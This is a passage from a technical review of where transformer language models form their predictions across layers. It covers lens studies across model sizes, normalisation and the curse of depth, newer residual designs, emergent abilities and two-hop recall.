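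| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL falls below half its peak | Top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 (11) | 0.79 (6) | 0.86 (4) |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 (10) | 0.93 (2) | 0.96 (1) |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 (20) | 0.85 (7) | 0.96 (2) |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 (20) | 0.95 (3) | 0.97 (2) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relative depth stays about the same as models grow, with a mild upward trend in the lens measures. For the cosine, a line fitted to the four models has a slope of 0.71. This is much closer to 0.63, the average relative depth and the slope expected if relative depth is constant, than to 1, the slope expected if the distance from the end is constant. For KL and overlap, the slopes are 1.00 and 1.02, which fit a constant distance from the end. But these changes happen so late, at average relative depths of 0.88 and 0.94, that a constant relative depth would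 give slopes nearly as steep, so the lens measures don't show which pattern holds.

The upward trend in KL also depends heavily on the smallest model, the 1.5B. Without it, the remaining values of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.95 show no steady trend. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the rise from 0.79 to 0.93 between them cannot come from added layers. The 7B model is more than twice as wide, with 3,584 numbers in its hidden state compared with 1,536. A wider network may form its predictions later, or the plain logit lens may be less accurate on its middle layers.

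Comparing the 14B and 32B models best isolates the effect of adding layers, because they have the same width and number of attention heads, although the 32B model also has wider feed-forward sublayers. On HellaSwag, the cosine turns positive 20 layers before the end in both models, so all 16 extra layers come before the switch. The number of layers left after the switch rises only from 15 to 17 on GSM8K and from 17 to 20 on AIME. The distance from the end is therefore nearly constant for this pair, but between the 7B and 14B models it doubles on HellaSwag, from 10 to 20 layers. Constant relative depth describes the trend across the whole family, but not the change between every two neighboring sizes.

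One value in the full results is clearly unreliable. For the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the KL rule gives a relative depth of 0.07 on GSM8K (layer 2 of 28). The overlap rule gives 0.86 for the same model and problems, and the KL rule gives 0.89 for the model on AIME. An unusually high divergence at the first layer could produce this result, because the KL rule uses half the peak value.

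### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás and colleagues also compared a small and a large model directly, using the base versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map $M$ to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's. They measured the error relative to the size of the state being predicted:

$$\frac{\|h^{\text{large}} - M h^{\text{small}}\|}{\|h^{\text{large}}\|}.$$

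Each layer of the larger model best matched the layer at about the same relative depth in the smaller one. Layer 14 of 28, for example, would correspond to layer 24 of 48. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same processing over more, smaller steps. If it used its upper layers for a new kind of computation, no layer of the smaller model should predict them well.

The maps took 80 GPU-days to train, and the experiment covers only this one pair. A diagonal pattern doesn't rule out a final stage that spans the same number of layers in both models. If the last six layers did the same job in both, layer 22 of the smaller model would match layer 42 of the larger one instead of layer 38. A shift of four layers is easy to miss because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. Repeating the experiment with the 64-layer model would double the shift.

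### A final stage that keeps its length

The best evidence for a fixed final stage comes from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026). They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and studied the lenses themselves, not only their predictions. The matrix in a tuned lens can be written as $I + A_\ell$, where the identity $I$ leaves the hidden state unchanged and $A_\ell$ is the correction. At each layer, they found the $k$ directions in the hidden state that the lens corrected most.

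They then measured how similar these directions were at neighbouring layers:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} \cos\theta_r .$$

The $\theta_r$ are the principal angles between the two sets of directions. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular. In all eight models, the similarity rose over the first layers, levelled off and fell towards the end. The two bends in the curve divide the network into three phases, which on average covered 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers.

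The researchers plotted the length of each phase against the number of layers in the model. The slopes show how many layers each phase gains for every layer added.

| Phase | Qwen2.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Last | 0.00 | 0.11 |

For every ten layers added to a Qwen2.5 model, the middle phase gains about nine, the first gains one and the last gains none. The last phase therefore starts a constant number of layers before the end. In OLMo 2, the last phase grows slightly, and the first phase gains a larger share of the added layers than in Qwen2.5.

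The share of positions where the tuned lens ranks the model's final token first rises from about 20 to 35 per cent over the first phase and reaches about 56 per cent in the middle phase. The plain logit lens does so at only about 1 per cent of positions in the first phase and 3 to 10 per cent in the middle phase, but at 30 to 50 per cent in the last. These readings suggest that in the last phase the model converts a mostly settled prediction into a form the unembedding can decode.

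In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the tuned lens recovered the final token at about 20 per cent of positions from layer 1. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for layer 1 is 28 to 33 per cent. Lombardo and colleagues take this as a sign that predictive information is present from the start. They are right, but much of that information could come from the current token alone. For example, "the" is a good guess after "of", regardless of the rest of the passage. Comparing the lens with a table of the most common next token for each token would show how much the first layer adds.

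The method also assumes one bend in each half of the network, so it would find three phases in any curve that rises and then falls. But this assumption doesn't force the last phase to have a constant length, which is the finding that matters here. The main weakness is that the slopes for each family are estimated from only a few models. The researchers also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they haven't shown that the phases do different jobs.

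A measurement that uses no lens gives some independent support. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned the hidden state by a large angle in every model. Middle layers turned it much less, by an average angle roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Doubling the number of layers therefore about halved the average angle per middle layer, and the sum of those angles stayed similar. This is consistent with a middle section that grows with depth while the two ends stay fixed, although each end here is just one layer.

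Liu and colleagues also found that in Pythia-410M, the hidden states of 99.6 per cent of tokens kept changing by fairly even steps throughout the middle layers. The exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. A prediction can therefore settle early while the hidden state keeps changing.

### Two boundaries in one network

Within a model family, one change can occur at a constant relative depth while another occurs at a constant distance from the end. Suppose every network in a family switches from building to refining at a relative depth of 0.6, and its final stage takes up the last six layers. With 28 layers, the switch comes at layer 17 and the final stage starts after layer 22. With 64 layers, the switch comes at layer 38 and the final stage starts after layer 58. The gap between them grows from 5 layers to 20.

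This arrangement explains most of the main results. Layer contributions, skipping and the cosine all reflect the switch to refining, which stays at a roughly constant relative depth. Lombardo and colleagues' last phase begins closer to the end of the network, when the answer starts to become readable. The arrangement also explains why the two teams' logit-lens results look different. Csordás and colleagues saw the divergence start to fall near the middle of the network, while Hu and colleagues recorded the layer at which it had fallen by half.

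Pythia models follow this pattern less closely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the logit lens on a task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens twice and must copy the next token from the first occurrence. The average relative depth at which the output converged was 0.75 for the 70M and 160M models, 0.80 for 410M, and 0.73 for both 1B and 1.4B.

The last two models have the same width but 16 and 24 layers, so the distance from the end grew from about 4.3 layers to 6.5. If the final stage had stayed the same length, the relative depth in the 1.4B model would have been about 0.82. This is direct evidence against a final stage of fixed length, at least for copying. But the two models differ by only eight layers, and copying may finish earlier than other kinds of prediction.

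The effect of width is even less clear. The 410M and 1.4B Pythia models both have 24 layers, and the wider 1.4B model converged earlier, at 0.73 instead of 0.80. In Qwen2.5, the wider of the two 28-layer models settled later by the KL rule. The two comparisons use different tasks, models and rules, so neither shows what width does in general.

The Pythia averages also don't show a large change in how depth varies between tokens. In the 410M model, the rarest tokens converged later than the most common ones by 15 per cent of the network's depth. In the 1.4B model, which has the same number of layers, the gap was 28 per cent. A tuned lens gave gaps of 15 and 21 per cent, a smaller increase. Even if two models have the same average depth, the difference in depth between easy and hard tokens may be greater in the larger one.

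Wei and colleagues found that larger models within a family usually scored higher on suitability for early exit, which remains hard to reconcile with either pattern. As layers were added, the score would stay about the same if similarity to the final output depended only on relative depth, and would fall if the rise in similarity stayed a fixed number of layers from the end.

### Comparing generations

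The comparisons so far are mostly between models of the same generation, which usually share their data and training methods. Across generations, these change too. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B both have 64 layers and the same width, so comparing them shows how much data and training methods can matter.

In Qwen2.5-32B, Hu and colleagues found that the second half of the layers had much less influence on later computation, which is the usual pattern. In Qwen3-32B, Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous positions. The model began combining information across positions only around layer 40, and its late layers made larger relative contributions than its early ones. The number of layers and the width can't explain this difference, so it must come from the data, the training or smaller changes to the architecture.

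The smaller models of the newer generation, Qwen3 8B and 14B, don't behave this way, though. They resemble the Llama models, with a less pronounced difference between the two halves. Comparing Qwen3 32B only with these smaller models might suggest that larger models use their layers differently, while comparing it only with the other 32B model would suggest a change between generations. Training several sizes with identical data and methods, and repeating some of the runs, would help separate these explanations.

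All of these models also have open weights. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in 2024, and none of these studies covers the much stronger closed models that developers have released since.

### Why more layers still help

Deeper models perform better on average, though it is not obvious why they should if they mostly spread the same work over more layers. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted test scores even after they accounted for the widths of the hidden state and the feed-forward sublayers. The result held when they also accounted for model family. They did not account for the amount of training data, which could explain part of the relationship.

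Liu and colleagues propose that extra layers improve accuracy by averaging out errors. They fitted the following formula to about 200 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{d^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $d$ is the width, $L$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $E$ the error that no model could remove. The exponent for layers, $\beta$, was 1.2 ± 0.3. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers would halve the part of the loss that depends on depth.

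Averaging across layers would produce this exponent. Suppose each layer estimates the same correction, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$. The average over L layers has variance $\sigma^2/L$. For small errors, the extra loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, so it also falls as 1/L.

A network that followed a smooth path in ever smaller steps could produce a similar exponent, but its successive layers should then change the hidden state in similar directions. In the Pythia models, these changes were only weakly related. Liu and colleagues don't treat this as conclusive by itself, so they used small artificial networks to distinguish between the two explanations. If averaging is the main effect, adding layers should make predictions steadily more precise, and there is less reason to expect a sudden new ability from depth alone.

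### Harder problems and reasoning training

Deeper models could also keep their extra layers in reserve for hard problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on the processing of later tokens. The score rises if a model relies more on its later layers. They calculated it for mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and for factual questions that required different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. It did not increase with difficulty in the Llama 3.1 models or in any of the three sizes of Qwen3.

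They also replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an average state, which erased what the model had stored there. If a model solved an arithmetic problem step by step across its layers, the numbers used in later steps should matter until later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers stopped mattering around the middle of the network. The Qwen3 models used more of their layers, but they also used the same number of layers for every step.

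In Hu and colleagues' results, depth doesn't consistently increase with difficulty either. In all four instruction-tuned models, the cosine turned positive three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but one to three layers earlier on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME is much harder. The difference between HellaSwag and the mathematics tests may come from the type of text. In the family stories in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, by contrast, some of the larger models began to solve short chains at earlier layers than long ones.

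Transformers do not seem bound to use a fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers, with 244 million parameters, on arithmetic alone, the models used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when training covered only the answers, perhaps because the models no longer had to predict the wording of unpredictable questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. This finding is based on a few individual examples, but it suggests that the pattern forms during pretraining and is hard to change afterwards.

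Training a model to write out its reasoning did not make it use more layers per token. Hu and colleagues compared models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with the base models they came from. On AIME, where extra depth would seem most useful, the reasoning and base models differed by at most two layers on each of the three measures at every size. The differences were small across all three datasets, and their direction varied with model size. Excluding the unreliable value of 0.07, the 1.5B and 7B reasoning models settled at the same layer as their base models or later, while the 14B and 32B reasoning models settled at the same layer or earlier.

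Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to the longer text they write. However, the models learned from examples written by another model rather than through their own reinforcement learning, so the result does not show whether long reinforcement learning runs change how many layers a model uses for each token.

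## How the design of the network affects the depth

Most of the models discussed so far add each layer's output to a single running sum. This design makes it harder for later layers to make large changes, and some of the largest models released in 2026 have replaced it. Two models can therefore differ in settling depth because their layers connect differently, even if they match in size and training.

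### Why late updates turn the stream less

In the usual design, known as pre-normalisation or Pre-LN, each sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the hidden state but adds its output to the original:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1})).$$

The network rescales the input to each sublayer to about the same size, but it doesn't rescale the running sum itself, so the sum grows as more layers add to it.

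*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through an idealised case in which every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and after n layers the stream has a length of about √n. The angle $\theta_n$ by which layer n turns the stream then satisfies

$$\sin\theta_n \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

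If each layer adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream, and these vectors are at right angles to each other, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Layer 4's vector is then 0.5 times as long as the resulting stream and turns it by 30 degrees, while layer 64's is 0.125 times as long and turns it by about 7 degrees. To overwrite what the stream already contains, a layer after 64 others would have to add a vector about eight times as long as each of theirs.

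A small turn means that one late layer can rarely reverse what the others have built up, so it usually takes several late layers to overturn a token's clear lead. A late layer still counts for no less than the others in the final sum, where all these vectors have the same length.

Real networks differ from this idealised case. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) notes that deeper layers have to produce disproportionately large outputs to keep their influence, and to some extent they do. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that the output of the feed-forward sublayers grew with depth in all 11 models measured and peaked in the final layers. In the idealised case, doubling the number of layers would reduce the average turn by about 29 per cent, but Liu and colleagues found that the turn roughly halved in Pythia's middle layers. The growth of the stream therefore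 explains only part of why middle layers change it so little in deep models.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that pre-normalisation wastes many of a model's layers. They use "curse of depth" to mean that deeper layers contribute much less than earlier ones, though still something. They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU. Removing a layer beyond the 18th often changed the score little, while removing an early layer lowered it greatly.

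BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the running sum after each addition (post-normalisation), showed the opposite pattern. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. The late layers mattered most in the post-normalisation model, while removing almost any layer after the first had a negligible effect in the pre-normalisation model. This is good evidence that normalisation affects which layers a model depends on, at least in small models.

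The theory behind the curse is less convincing. It concerns a layer's derivative, which describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. With pre-normalisation, the derivative is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows. Sun and colleagues argue that deep layers therefore end up close to the identity and do little. But their bounds allow the stream's variance to grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially with depth. They derive their result from the exponential case, whereas the idealised case above gives linear growth. A layer can also add a lot to the stream even if its derivative is close to the identity. For example, if a layer added the same large vector to every hidden state, its derivative would be exactly the identity.

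Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In a 12-layer model, it held the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. It also lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers did more damage with the scaling than without it, which suggests that the model relied on them more.

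It is not obvious why shrinking the inputs to late layers should give those layers more influence. Suppose each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, so that layer n adds a vector of length 1/√n. The stream then grows much more slowly, but the sine of the angle by which layer 64 turns it falls from 0.125 to about 0.06. Late layers would turn the stream more only if training made up for the scaling with larger weights.

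In larger models, LayerNorm Scaling seems to make predictions settle earlier. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and read their layers with a tuned lens. With LayerNorm Scaling, the readings matched the final top tokens at earlier layers than in the ordinary model, and accuracy on a reasoning task peaked earlier. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scaling did not improve the loss (1.97, compared with 1.96 without it). *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the scaling shrinks the contributions of deep layers too much as networks get deeper. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports tests of up to 512 layers, in which models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models improved up to 256.

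Kapl and colleagues also tested models grown during training by repeatedly inserting four copied layers into the middle of a shallower network. On one reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The best grown model scored 18.59 on mathematical word problems and the ordinary one 13.75, although both had a loss of 1.96. So the way a network is trained can change the depth at which it forms its predictions, even when the final architecture and loss are the same.

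### Idle layers or many small votes

Removing a layer can leave a model's answer unchanged because the layer does nothing, or because many other layers do similar work. Suppose one token ends up 10 points ahead of another because each of 20 late layers adds half a point to its lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 9.5 points and the same answer, but removing all 20 leaves no lead. Tests that remove one layer at a time can't distinguish this network from one with 20 layers that do nothing.

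Lad and colleagues, whose paper introduced the four-stage account described earlier, favour the second explanation. In their account, candidate next tokens form in the third stage, which begins about halfway through the network. They call this stage "prediction ensembling" because many components each contribute a little to the prediction, and they call the final, suppressing stage "residual sharpening".

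The evidence for the later stages comes partly from individual neurons. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of particular tokens, and "suppression neurons" lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber them. The divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final output falls as prediction neurons become more common. This fits the account but does not show that the neurons cause the fall.

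In another test, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 32 highly active neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. The information was therefore spread over many neurons, although the model may not combine it as the classifiers did.

GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy after one layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. This is good evidence that these layers are not idle, because deleting an idle layer would do no harm. It suggests that they make useful contributions that don't depend much on the layers' exact order.

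The choice of test matters too. An MMLU question only requires the model to rank one letter above three others, so a layer could noticeably change the probabilities of many tokens without affecting the score. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B affected the next-token distribution about as much as earlier ones. Predictions may therefore still be changing in late layers, even though the pruning results show that single late layers are often dispensable.

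### The same pattern in protein models

Researchers can use models trained on proteins to check whether this pattern is specific to human language. These models read sequences of amino acids instead of words, and many fill in hidden positions using context from both sides. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, examined 26 models from seven families. In most families, skipping an early layer changed later computation more than skipping a late one did. In the ESM2 family, the difference was already visible at 35 million parameters and grew with model size up to 15 billion.

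Two families differed from the rest. In ESM3, which also reads protein structure, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly near the start. ProGen3 followed the general pattern, but the difference between its early and late layers did not grow with size. ProGen3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, and Siji and colleagues note that its result would fit earlier findings that sparse language models use their depth better.

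Tuned-lens readings of ESM2 approached the final output gradually, but in the larger versions, agreement with the final top token rose most in the last few layers. This rise means the top token was still changing at some positions, although the researchers see these layers as mainly refining the model's confidence. A late layer can therefore change the top token even if it has little effect on other layers.

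### Replacing the single running sum

Two newer designs change how layers pass on their results. Hyper-connections carry several parallel streams, often four, instead of one. If the rows of $X_{\ell-1}$ are the streams before layer $\ell$, the formula in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model series, becomes

$$X_\ell = B_\ell X_{\ell-1} + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_{\ell-1}).$$

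$A_\ell$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another, and $C_\ell$ sets how much of the layer's output goes to each. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers, so its models use a constrained version, mHC, in which the entries of $B_\ell$ can't be negative and each row and column sums to 1. This stops the mixing from amplifying the streams.

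Attention residuals, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Moonshot AI proposed in *Attention Residuals*, let each sublayer choose among earlier outputs. With $v_0$ as the token's initial vector and $v_i$ as the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{i\to\ell} = 1.$$

In the standard design, every weight is 1. With attention residuals, the network computes the weights with a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but over earlier sublayers instead of earlier positions in the text. The weights sum to 1, so a sublayer's input can't keep growing just because more layers have contributed to it. A version with less overhead, block attention residuals, adds up the outputs within each block of layers and applies the weights only to the block totals. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, puts its overhead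 at about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use.

### Ten designs at the same size

In September 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared ten designs in *DEPTHBENCH* to see which benefit from extra layers. They tested the standard design, four variants of normalisation (including LayerNorm Scaling), hyper-connections, mHC, full and block attention residuals, and MoDA, which lets attention look up information from earlier layers. Every model in the main comparison had about 400 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, so models with more layers had to be narrower. They ranged from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 70 layers with a width of 640. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

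The table shows the validation loss for three designs at 16 and 32 layers. The last two columns, explained below, describe pairs of later layers in the 32-layer models.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with strong dependence | Pairs sensitive to swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |
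| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |

Trading width for depth made the standard design slightly worse, raising its perplexity by about 2 per cent, and the two newer designs slightly better, lowering theirs by about 3 per cent. Both newer designs kept improving up to 70 layers. Narrower models need fewer parameters for their vocabulary, which leaves more for the layers, but the trend remained when the researchers fixed the total size of the layers at 300 million parameters.

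Full attention residuals also benefited from depth at 1.6 billion parameters, but hyper-connections showed no clear improvement there. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections may need more careful tuning at that size. The versions designed to use fewer resources or be more stable didn't benefit consistently from extra layers either. Block attention residuals did best at 20 layers, with a loss of 2.715. Their loss rose to 2.730 at 32 layers but was still well below the standard design's 2.782, so a design can lower the loss without making good use of additional layers.

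### Where predictions form in the new designs

The researchers then examined pairs of layers in the last three quarters of each network. They counted a pair as strongly dependent if skipping the first layer changed the second layer's contribution by more than 45 per cent of its size, and as sensitive to swapping if exchanging the two layers changed the loss by more than 15 per cent. By both measures, later layers were much more specialised in the new designs.

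Sensitivity to swapping doesn't directly measure how much a layer contributes, though. Kapl and colleagues' grown models relied more on their late layers than ordinary models did, yet swapping whole blocks hurt them less. Removing single layers can also mislead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing a later layer usually reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy only slightly, both with the standard design and with hyper-connections, but only the models with hyper-connections benefited from greater depth.

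Measured with the logit lens, the divergence from the final output fell steadily from layer to layer in the standard design. With hyper-connections it also fell smoothly, but the earlier layers were further from the final output. With full attention residuals it fluctuated more, and the researchers suggest that the network continues to retrieve earlier results and combines some of them late. With such fluctuations, defining depth as the first close match could give a much earlier layer than defining it as the point after which the prediction stays settled.

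However, the lens read something different in each design. In the standard design it read the running sum, and with hyper-connections it read the total of the four streams. With full attention residuals it read the mixture prepared for the next layer, which that layer may use for something other than predicting the next token. Suppose layer 10 produces the right answer, the mixture at layer 20 leaves it out, and the output stage gives it a large weight. The lens would then miss the answer at layer 20, even though the network still had it. A better probe would apply the output stage's weights to the results available at each layer.

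### Comparing Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 with older models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention residuals, and DeepSeek V4 uses mHC. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from outside Moonshot that also uses block attention residuals. We can't assume that a depth trend measured in Llama or Qwen2.5 holds for these models. If predictions appeared to settle later in Kimi K3, the cause could be its size, its training, its residual design or a lens applied to the wrong mixture of layer outputs.

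A layer's number can overstate how many sequential steps led up to it. In the 32-layer model with block attention residuals, Wang and colleagues found that the first eight layers mostly reread the token's initial vector instead of building on one another. A prediction that settles at layer 20 of such a network may therefore have gone through far fewer than 20 steps in sequence. The researchers used about eight blocks, as Kimi K3 does, but their models are thousands of times smaller, so Kimi K3 may not have the same weakness.

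DeepSeek V4 may be easier to compare with older models. In the small mHC models that Wang and colleagues tested, repeated mixing made the four streams nearly alike. Their effective rank, a measure of how many distinct directions remain after mixing, was 1.44 to 1.65 out of a possible 4, compared with 2.53 to 2.81 for unconstrained hyper-connections. If the streams in DeepSeek V4 are also nearly alike, a lens that combines them would lose less information. But DeepSeek V4 also differs from its predecessor in its attention and its optimiser, so a change in depth between the two could have several causes.

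Depth trends are therefore most reliable among models that share a residual design and a training method. For comparing different designs, copying information from one run into another would be a fairer test than a plain lens, provided that researchers copy everything the later layers can read. They would need to copy the hidden state in the standard design, all the streams with hyper-connections, and all the saved outputs with attention residuals. The first layer at which copying reliably makes the second run give the first run's answer would then have a similar meaning in each network.

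## Sudden gains in ability and the order of steps inside the network

A capability jump is a steep rise in a task score over a short span of training or scale. Depth could help explain some jumps, because a network can only answer a two-step question in one forward pass if it finishes the first step early enough to leave layers that can do the second. A small change in the layer where the first step finishes could therefore change the score a lot. But the way a test is scored can also make steady progress look sudden, so some apparent jumps may not reflect a sudden change inside the network.

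### Are the jumps real?

Jason Wei and colleagues made the idea of sudden gains in ability well known in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). As Wu and Lo summarise it in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), scores on some tasks stay flat even while training compute grows a hundredfold, then improve sharply at a threshold that is hard to predict. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that harsh metrics produce much of this effect. The jumps they examined occurred mainly on multiple-choice tasks and tasks that require an exact match with the right answer.

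Scoring by exact match can make a steady improvement look like a jump. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. The score barely changes at first and then climbs steeply, even though accuracy on each token improves at a constant rate.

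One reply compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics.

Wu and Lo's reply splits tasks by difficulty. They tested 56 models on multiple-choice questions, using a continuous score that rewards any increase in the probability of the correct option:

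$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(1-\hat p_t\right)^2 .$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions and $\hat p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the correct option, divided by the total probability it gives to all the available options. With this score, the jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian, but a sharp rise remained on MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems.

Wu and Lo grouped the questions by difficulty and found two opposite trends within the flat stretch before the jump. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose and then fell, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began to rise again, and the overall score then climbed. On one hard question, about where heat "doesn't" flow from, smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18 per cent, compared with 29 per cent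 for the option that would be right without the "doesn't".

The sorting may exaggerate this pattern. Wu and Lo defined a hard question as one on which models below the threshold did badly, so the group's scores must be low somewhere in that range. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the dip remains.

Harsh metrics explain some jumps in ability but not all, and large jumps still happen. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and by November the best models scored 70 per cent or more. These scores come from different models, so they don't show that any one model improved suddenly during training, and they don't show whether the number of layers each prediction needs had changed.

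### How a gradual shift could cause a sudden gain

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without a shortcut, a model has to retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then the fact that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop, and the entity that links them, here Lennon, the bridge entity. If the network identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply the spouse, it may store both facts and still fail to combine them.

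In an invented 32-layer model, suppose that only layers 17 to 19 can supply the second fact, so the first step has to finish by layer 16. Over the course of training, the average layer at which the first step finishes moves gradually from 20 to 14. Some questions are quicker than others, and their layers follow a normal distribution around the average. With an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the share of questions that meet the deadline is about

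$$\Phi\left(\frac{16.5-m}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the extra half layer allows for rounding.

| Average layer of the first step | Accuracy if s = 1 | Accuracy if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 19 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 18 | 7% | 31% |
| 17 | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 69% | 57% |
| 15 | 93% | 69% |
| 14 | 99% | 80% |

With a small spread, moving the first step by only three layers raises accuracy from 7 to 93 per cent. With a larger spread, the same movement raises it from 31 to 69 per cent, which looks like ordinary progress. A gradual shift therefore causes a jump only if most questions start to meet the deadline at about the same time. If a test mixes spouses, capitals and birth years, each kind of fact could have a different deadline, which would also make accuracy rise more gradually.

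A continuous metric wouldn't remove this kind of jump, because the model actually becomes able to answer the questions. But measuring where the final answer settles could easily miss the cause of the jump. The network works out the first step earlier in the text, at the word "Imagine", and the final answer appears only after layer 17 in any case. Finding the cause would require tracking the bridge entity instead.

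### Two-step questions in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order of steps in six open models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the prompt missing. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", for example, may have learned a direct association between the song and Ono.

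They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it failed even though it could recall each fact separately. To find the bridge entity, they copied the hidden state over the last token of "Imagine" into a second prompt, where the model had to describe whatever was there. They recorded the first layer whose state made the model name Lennon. They used the same method at the last position of the original prompt to find the final answer. The table shows the average layers.

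| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
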